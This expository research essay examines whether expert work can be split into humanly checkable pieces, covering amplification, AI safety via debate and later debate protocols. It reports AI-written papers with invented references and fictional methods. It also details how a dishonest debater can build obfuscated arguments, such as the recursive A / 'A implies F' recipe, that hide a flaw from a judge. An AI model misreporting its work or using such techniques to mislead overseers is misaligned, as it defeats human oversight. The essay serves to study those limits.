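# Limits of splitting expert work into pieces that people can check

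## What it means to split work for checking

Some work is too long or too specialised for one person to check. People usually divide such work, as auditors do when they check a company's books account by account. Dividing a task, or the checking of it, into smaller pieces is called decomposition. AI safety researchers took it up around 2016 as a way for people to supervise machines that might one day outperform them. It has since become a practical matter, because AI systems now write research reports faster than anyone can read them. Some kinds of work can be divided well, but others can hardly be divided at all.

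Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, is a fair example of the difficulty. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run goes through 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four scientific reports. The developers assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each of the run's 166 data analyses. At those rates, redoing one run would take about four months of full-time work, which is more time than any journal referee has.

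Kosmos's developers split the checking into 102 statements from three reports. They asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted, using their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers behind it. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The last figure is imprecise because it rests on few statements (the percentages imply 11 out of 19), but the gap is wide. Even a scientist who confirms every statement in a report has not yet judged whether Kosmos ran the right analyses, or whether the conclusion follows from them.

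Reading the finished text carefully is a poor substitute. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of 75 AI-written papers in which every baseline system produced papers with broken chains of evidence: invented references, fictional method sections, and scores on the wrong scale. Evaluations that looked only at presentation could not detect these failures. The auditors were introducing a rival system, so they had a reason to look hard at the others. Careful reading is even less adequate when there are many papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, more than human referees could read in any reasonable time, as Eigner, Süli and Hollós observe in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with a version for Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formally written proof). *Ignore the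 Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes splitting peer review along similar lines. People would read a 1,500-word brief and judge whether the work is worth pursuing, while machines would verify an appendix of any length.

Dividing up the checking of a task is different from dividing up the task itself. A mathematician may find a proof through a hunch that no team could have divided up, and a referee can still check the proof line by line. Other work is easy to divide but hard to check in pieces. Ten people can write the ten chapters of a safety plan in a week. The plan can still fail because chapter three relies on a valve that is removed in chapter eight, and a checker who reads only one chapter won't notice the conflict.

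Checking work is often easier than doing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this difference to the one in complexity theory between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can verify quickly. The paper gives the example of a person who may have no idea how to make a robot do a backflip but can see whether it worked. Separating the two jobs also limits the damage from bad work. Eigner and colleagues point out that if an untrusted program finds a proof and a small trusted program checks it, an error in the finder can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

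### Four conditions for a useful split

For a split to help with checking, four things have to hold:

1. The pieces exist, and someone can find them.
2. Someone can judge each piece by a local check, that is, without seeing the rest.
3. The aggregation rule, which turns the verdicts on the pieces into a verdict on the whole, is valid, and someone can check that it is.
4. The errors that slip through are rare enough for the whole to stand.

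Whether work can be split into pieces that people can check separately depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described the favourable case in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat evens out within a room in hours and across the building in days, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough. Simon thought that such systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones but common in nature. He also counted books as hierarchies because they divide into chapters, sections and sentences, but this division is no evidence that the links between chapters are weak. Even where good pieces exist, finding them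 may take as much understanding as the task itself.

Checking pieces separately can fail when a checker needs to know the rest of the work to judge a piece correctly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider how to identify the largest risks in implementing a hundred-page design document. They hope that a person who sees only small parts of the document can break this question into smaller ones, until each depends on an isolated fact. This works if each risk comes from one place in the document, but if a risk arises from pages 12 and 80 together, someone has to think of asking about the two pages together. Checkers then need global context, which is information spread across the whole work without which they will misjudge the piece.

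A local check can also give a correct result about something other than the author's claim. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim from the artefact that a tool checks, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. For example, a script can run without error on a different sample from the one the paper describes.

How well people can judge a piece depends on the kind of task it is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) follow the AI researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph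 shows a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves.

The bus is also a small example of tacit knowledge, which an expert can use but cannot fully put into words. When an expert splits off a piece of work for someone else, she can pass on only what she can state. If judging the piece takes a feel she built up over years, her instructions will leave that out, and she may not realize it.

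Then someone has to combine the verdicts. The simplest rule is to accept the whole if every piece passes. This is valid only if the pieces jointly imply the conclusion, which is one more claim to check. Many questions need a more complicated rule. Christiano and colleagues discuss the choice between two designs for a public transit system. The question splits easily into usefulness, cost and risk, and each of those splits further, down to waiting times and interest rates. But someone still has to decide how much inconvenience a given saving is worth, and that judgment is fuzzy even when the separate answers are precise. Pieces of evidence can also be hard to combine. Ten studies that support a conclusion but share one doubtful assumption are worth much less than ten independent studies. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a safety assessment could go catastrophically wrong in this way even if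 no single piece of evidence in it is wrong.

Some early evidence suggests that work can fail as a whole even when its pieces are good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the output, rejected both attempts because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases are very few, but the graders knew the whole problem, which few reviewers do.

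### How small errors add up

Suppose an argument has $n$ steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then the whole argument is right with probability $p^n$. With 100 steps, that is about 37% if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% if each is 99.9% reliable. For the whole argument to be 99% reliable, each step can go wrong only about once in 10,000 times. The scientists who checked Kosmos found that its statements were 79.4% reliable on average. At that rate, a conclusion that needed ten statements would have all ten right about one time in ten.

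Checking can improve these odds a great deal. If an author gets 99% of steps right and a reviewer catches and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance that the whole argument is correct rises from 37% to 90%. If the reviewer catches and repairs only half the mistakes, that chance rises to about 61%.

Simon used the same arithmetic in a parable about two watchmakers. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and each time they add a part there is a 1% chance that the telephone interrupts them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces, so he completes fewer than 50 watches in a million attempts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and completes about nine in ten of them. He succeeds because he sees at once when a subassembly has fallen apart and rebuilds it. Grouping the steps of an argument in the same way helps only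 if someone catches the mistakes at the end of each group. Without that check, an argument made of ten groups of ten steps, each group about 90% likely to be right, still has only a 37% chance of being right throughout.

The independence assumption is rarely exact. If mistakes cluster, a long chain is more likely to contain none than the formula implies, but repeated checking becomes less effective. Two reviewers who each miss one mistake in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their blind spots are unrelated, and one in ten if their blind spots are the same. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make correlated errors because they share weights, training processes and data.

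How rare undetected errors must be depends on what happens after the check. In most fields an undetected error does limited harm, because later experiments or experience reveal it. But a final check is the last judgement before people rely on the work, so no further review corrects its errors. Bowkis and colleagues think research on aligning AI (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) will often be in this position, since developers who trust an overly optimistic safety assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

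The person who makes the final check does not have to redo all the earlier work. Eigner and colleagues reserve four decisions for people: stating the claims before the tools run, reviewing how the software interpreted any ambiguous claim, ruling on mismatches between claim and artefact, and confirming who contributed what. They argue that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful to an author's meaning, so someone responsible for the claim has to decide what it meant.

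### Three proposals from 2016 to 2018

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do or check hard thinking by splitting it into many small tasks, each given to someone who sees little of the whole. The non-profit Ought built a research project on this idea and presented the work in May 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and being able to delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of oneself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, and in the next round each copy gets 100 assistants too. One form of the hypothesis allows each person only ten minutes. This raises the question of what such a tree of people could not work out. The idea is attractive for safety because people could supervise the steps of the reasoning. Ought contrasts this with systems that people supervise only by their final results.

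The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an unlimited version of splitting work in January 2016, in an essay that he reposted as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. A reader asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and ten queries to the level below. Christiano guessed that they could start without knowing calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether many people with a day each can build an understanding that takes one person years.

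Iterated amplification trains a model by splitting questions. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to imitate the combined result, and repeat. At first the model's answers are random and the person does all the work. As the model learns to answer easy questions, the two together can handle slightly harder ones. Christiano and colleagues tried this in October 2018 on five algorithmic puzzles. One was to apply a permutation $\sigma$ many times over, which splits exactly because $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of a person, and the researchers say the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Training also discards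 the decomposition, so the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way, without the pieces that people could have inspected.

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in May 2018, splits only the checking. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The argument for an answer forms a tree, in which each claim splits into supporting subclaims until someone can judge each one directly. The tree may be far too large to read, but the judge follows only the path on which the opponents disagree. For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that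 half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For numbers of up to 64 binary digits, this takes about 64 rounds, while a full count would mean testing about 18 billion billion numbers.

In theory, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way, but only problems in NP by judging answers directly. All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The claim holds in the prime-counting game because if the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and a strong enough opponent can find it. They say that whether it holds for arguments in ordinary language is an empirical question.

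## Large arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Debate was meant to let a judge follow a single line of an argument far too large to read and still reach the right verdict. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and every other destination, but the judge doesn't need it. Assuming both sides argue as well as possible, Alice would have raised any better objection to Bali, so these few statements indicate how the full comparison would come out.

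### The 2018 theorem

The theorem makes this exact for a simplified judge, a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length). Working alone, $H$ can settle the problems in P. If Alice may first offer a statement for $H$ to check, it can settle the problems in NP. If Bob may then reply, Alice is right only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, the condition for Alice to be right about a question $q$ becomes

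$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice has an opening statement, and an answer to every reply Bob could make at each turn, that lead the judge to accept in the end. A standard result in complexity theory is that every problem in PSPACE has this form, with a number of turns that grows only polynomially. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is running a simulation for an exponential number of steps.

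If Alice's answer is right, she can win whatever Bob says, and if it is wrong, Bob can win whatever she says. The judge sees one path through the tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only because both debaters chose every move perfectly.

Perfect moves can take a lot of computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can reliably pick out the miscounted half only if he knows the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for numbers of $n$ binary digits. For 64 digits that is about four billion steps, which is easy for a modern computer. For 256 digits it is more than $10^{38}$, which is infeasible. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power to find out what limits the judge alone would impose. They called the result an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything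 in PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that finding the flawed subproblem may be much harder than creating the subproblems.

### Debates about physics

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood physics stood in for powerful AI systems, and the judge knew much less. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

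The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team later screened its judges with a short test, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but still find the debates hard.

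The first debates were in free text, and they didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on one. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into explicit claims and argue about one at a time.

This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about a melting iceberg with air inside it, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one claim and the ice plus the air when defending another. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when the original statement was made. The copy doesn't know which answer would be convenient later, so it has to keep to one meaning or contradict itself. People can't be copied, so the team proposed using a teammate who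 had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The researchers also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue, which stopped dishonest debaters from stalling with irrelevant questions.

Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

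She still had the perpetual motion argument, which a judge might well have found more convincing. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Under the team's rules, if one debater makes an argument and the other can't show a flaw in it, the judge assumes it is correct.

The prime-counting game also fails when the debaters' abilities are limited. Suppose both know the true total for a large range, but can count exactly only within small blocks and have to estimate the totals for ranges of sizes in between. Alice claims eight primes too many. At each halving she spreads the excess evenly over the two halves, so both of her numbers look plausible. Bob knows that at least one of them is wrong, but he has to guess which. If ten halvings lead to 1,024 small blocks and Alice's estimates are good, only about eight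 blocks will end up with a false count, and Bob will reach one of them in about one of every 128 debates.

### The obfuscated argument

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a large argument for a false conclusion that contains only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

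Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater says yes. She runs a test that shows that a number is composite without finding its factors, and she gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, and picks a number $X$:

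1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$.

The dishonest debater chooses $X$ so that both claims seem equally likely to be true. The claims need to cover only the numbers below the square root of RSA-2048, because the smaller of its two prime factors must lie there. Exactly one claim is then false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one. If she could always tell which half contained the factor, she could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand steps. So objecting to the right claim every time is as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

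Nobody is publicly known to have factored RSA-2048. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports using Claude to factor a 270-digit number from the same series in September 2026. At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but there was no public evidence for it, according to Paganini (2026) in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*. Anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, so the judge could easily recognise the flaw if a debater could find it.

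The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument. He says that the proof of the primality test contains a mistake, but that he can't find it because the proof is long. Each debater then says that the other's argument has a flaw that is too hard to locate.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. A judge could learn that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that there is none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would prove little. They think the arguments from the physics debates are harder to tell apart.

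They also give a recipe that needs no cryptography. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false. If $A$ is true, the implication is false, and if $A$ is false, the first assertion is false. Bob doesn't know whether $A$ is true, so he can't tell which assertion to attack.

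Alice can defend each assertion in the same way. To defend $A$, she picks another uncertain statement $B$ and asserts "$B$ implies $A$" and "($B$ implies $A$) implies $A$". Both hold if $A$ is true, but if $A$ is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on $B$. When $A$ is false, each round therefore doubles the number of assertions but leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds one assertion in 1,024 is false. If Bob has to guess which branch to follow each round, he will find the false assertion in only one debate out of 1,024.

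The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be strong enough to support her answer if the judge grants it. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

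### Why honest arguments can look the same

Honest arguments are often long and can be ruined by a single error, so a judge who distrusted all such arguments would often reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew honest argument trees for two of their physics questions. One tree already had about 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it. The debaters also gave similar answers to the final questions. At most, one side gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

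The judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says it probably has no serious flaw, and the other says it probably has one somewhere. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so checking a few steps rarely shows the judge which kind she has. If one of 1,024 steps is false and she checks 20 at random, she has about a 2% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, she would have to check about 920 steps, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

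This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw. Such an argument is either small enough to search thoroughly or robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many of its steps are wrong. If it took 100 false steps out of 1,024 to make the conclusion false, a judge who checked 20 steps at random would find at least one false one about 87% of the time. Debate could still help people with arguments too large to understand unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the AI system. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

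A reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument before the debate starts, so that the other can search it for contradictions. The reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down. If debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can solve problems in the class MA, where a judge can check a short written proof using some random choices, rather than PSPACE as in the original theorem.

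Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably. The resulting tree of questions may look just like one built from good subquestions, and someone may have to work through the whole tree to tell the difference.

### Knowing an answer without being able to prove it to a layperson

Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in many more situations than those where they could, in a reasonable time, write an argument that establishes this confidence and that a layperson can verify at every step. A physicist can use concepts that make an argument short. Without them, the argument may become so long that she can't find the mistakes in it herself. She may also trust those concepts because they have worked in hundreds of problems, and this tacit knowledge is hard to turn into steps.

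An AI system can also be unable to find the flaw in a large argument. On a podcast hosted by Filan in April 2021, Barnes considered a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and its opponent could challenge either number. But neither debater is likely to remember the results for each part of the data, so the opponent can't tell which number to challenge. Debate is better suited to knowledge gained through explicit reasoning than to knowledge gained by finding patterns in many examples.

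### Could judges learn to recognise these arguments?

One objection is that people may be able to recognise obfuscated arguments in practice. An experienced physicist, for example, might notice that someone has chosen a strangely messy approach to a simple problem. One reader proposed that the honest debater should then start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated.

The reply was that this is the natural next step, but that the honest debater may find her suspicion hard to justify. She may be suspicious because she has done many physics problems and this approach feels messy. That may be a good reason for her, but the judge cannot check it, and the argument has to look suspicious to the judge, not just to an expert. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that an argument from energy would normally be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no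 idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

Barnes and Christiano also considered whether a judge could detect a dishonest argument because it differs from the debater's real reasons for her belief. But an honest debater may also have to replace her real reasons, which depend on intuition, with a longer argument that the judge can follow. They add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. This shows that experts who are trying to find the truth can miss flaws, but not that a dishonest debater can produce such flaws at will.

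The reply to the objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Barnes said in the interview that the team hadn't robustly shown experimentally that people can do this. The researchers had built some of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that someone could get good at it with practice. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

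The study was small and exploratory, but the Bernoulli debate shows that refuting a lie is not always easier than telling one. A competent person was fairly sure that an argument was wrong and couldn't say where. This one case doesn't show how often that happens, whether another physicist could have found the mistake in an afternoon, or whether AI systems would be better at building such arguments or at seeing through them. All the questions came from physics, and other fields may offer more or fewer chances to hide a flaw.

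Theory supports the concern more firmly, though it can't show how often the problem occurs either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI system that solves a problem in steps that people can't judge. Translating those steps into ones people can judge may make the work far longer. If the length grows with the square of the original, a million steps become a trillion. A debate could avoid writing them all out if the second debater could point to the one step that needed expanding. But in the worst case, exactly one of the first debater's answers is false and neither side knows which, so the second debater has to check them all and the debate no longer avoids the extra work. Later protocols, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), avoid the problem for some tasks.

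## When checking a few pieces is enough

Barnes and Christiano had already noted that a judge can spot-check an argument if its conclusion still holds even when many of its steps are false. In 2025 and 2026, computer scientists proved theorems based on this observation. They measured how sensitive a conclusion is to mistakes in its parts, designed debates in which a few checks are enough when that sensitivity is low, and worked out how many checks any such debate needs.

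### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In earlier debates Bob had to say which of Alice's subclaims was false, and an obfuscated argument defeated him because he didn't know. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

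1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives his own probability for the answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, Alice gains points if she named the direction of the difference correctly, and loses points if she got it wrong.
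4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the last level a person judges the subclaim, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was off and whether she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice's claim needs all ten of her subclaims, and exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says the claim is false because one subclaim is false. He says it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She then picks a subclaim for a person to judge. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

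Now suppose the claim is true and a dishonest Bob gives the same numbers. Alice knows that all ten subclaims are true, so she says 90% is too low and gains 0.1 points every time. Bob was completely wrong about the main claim but lost only 0.1 points. If the argument has more levels, he can make the error smaller at each one. After three levels of ten subclaims each, his estimates are off by only 0.001.

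The points at stake therefore have to grow from level to level, at a rate that depends on how stable the decomposition is. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if the answer to the whole claim is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. For ten subclaims that must all be true, $\rho$ is 10. For a majority vote with two thirds in favour, it is about 4, however many votes there are. Multiplying the stakes by $\rho$ at each level stops Bob from saving points by spreading his error.

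If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims and can split the question in a $\rho$-stable way, she can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ points in a debate with $d$ levels, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes gives wrong answers, some strategy for Bob limits her average score to about that figure multiplied by the fraction of questions she gets right. Alice therefore scores better by being honest, but the difference is small. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/4,096 of a point, while the final human judgement is worth up to one point.

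Only the first guarantee needs stability. If all of Alice's honest arguments are unstable, she may lose even though she is right, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The second guarantee still protects the judge from false arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer who can't find a bug can still doubt the program and ask for tests. The programmer then has to supply enough tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test.

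The second guarantee has some weaknesses:

- It holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't promise the right verdict on any particular one.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find him some other way.
- The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten.
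- Bob needs access to whatever Alice knows. Irving said in an online discussion of the protocol that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The original main theorem also contained an error. The 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is, given the others) when it should have used the separate probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026 with all six as authors.

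### Measuring how much a few false pieces matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen in October 2026, describes a simpler form of debate. Bob only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, and no longer has to estimate whether anything is true.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under an aggregation rule that both sides agreed on beforehand. Bob then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule, and Alice has to split that one in turn. This continues until they reach a final subclaim, which a person judges.

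The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written $\rho$. Some sets of Alice's answers would overturn her conclusion if all the answers in the set were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that the weights in every such set add up to at least 1, keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is $\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of these sets, because correcting them would overturn the conclusion. So if Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of picking a wrong answer. The corrected definition of stability in prover-estimator debate leads to the same number.

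In the researchers' example, people would accept a claim if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet this standard. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet it, and Alice has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, which the researchers round to 4. Checking one of the 66 at random would reveal a misreported paper about one time in four. If Bob checks ten different papers, he has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

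If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to make the claim false. Each of the 50 papers has a weight of 1, so $\rho$ is 50. Ten checks would find a single misreported paper only 20% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The rules of the debate let him point out instead that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

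The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the claim also depends on one dataset being genuine. A fake dataset could overturn the conclusion by itself, so this subclaim gets a weight of 1, and $\rho$ rises from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob should check the dataset about one time in five. If he chose evenly among the dataset and the 66 papers, he would check it only one time in 67.

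When every subclaim has to be true, each has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims. A safety checklist of 99 essential items therefore has a sensitivity of 99, and spot checks are a poor way to find one false item. Both arguments involve 99 judgements, which may all be equally easy, and differ only in how the answers combine.

This debate also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question separately, provided people judge the final subclaims correctly and Alice can find a decomposition within the limit when her claim is true. Bob also has one strategy that works well against any Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on hers. The researchers think this would make training easier.

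### The cost of deeper arguments

In a real argument, checking whether one paper is correct and supports the claim may be too much for one person. Alice then has to split that subclaim too, and the risk of missing a lie grows with each level. If her main claim is false, Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance at each level of following a false claim to a false subclaim. After $d$ levels, he has at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of reaching a false statement that a person can recognise, so he needs about $\rho^d$ runs of the debate to have a good chance of catching her. Checking the whole tree would take $q^d$ judgements if every claim splits into $q$ subclaims.

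For five levels, this works out as follows:

| Each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and holds if | $\rho$ | Runs of the debate, about $\rho^5$ | Judgements for the whole tree, $99^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| most are true, and Alice says two thirds are | about 4 | about 1,000 | 9.5 billion |
| most are true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | about 313 million | 9.5 billion |
| all are true | 99 | 9.5 billion | 9.5 billion |

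With 1,024 runs, Bob is guaranteed only about a 63% chance of catching Alice at least once. For a 99% chance, he needs about 4,700 runs, still a tiny fraction of the tree. But stability only slows the growth in the number of runs needed. With ten levels, a sensitivity of 4 requires about a million runs.

The obfuscated arguments of Barnes and Christiano fit this description. In these arguments, Alice repeatedly defends a statement with two other statements that must both be true. Here $\rho$ and $q$ are both 2, so random checking saves nothing.

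Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen also proved a matching lower bound. If every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker needs human judgement on a number of questions that grows like $\rho^d$ to tell reliably whether the conclusion is true. To be right 90% of the time with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, she needs at least 819 questions. No way of choosing questions gets around this limit, even if she can see the whole tree and base each question on earlier answers. The limit counts an honest Bob's questions together with hers.

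The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would answer is to ask. It also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since one answer could otherwise settle many of them. In practice, human judgement is more predictable than this. Someone who has seen a reviewer reject one paper for its statistics can guess what she will think of another with the same statistics. The researchers conclude that better debates will have to use some knowledge of this kind, though they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

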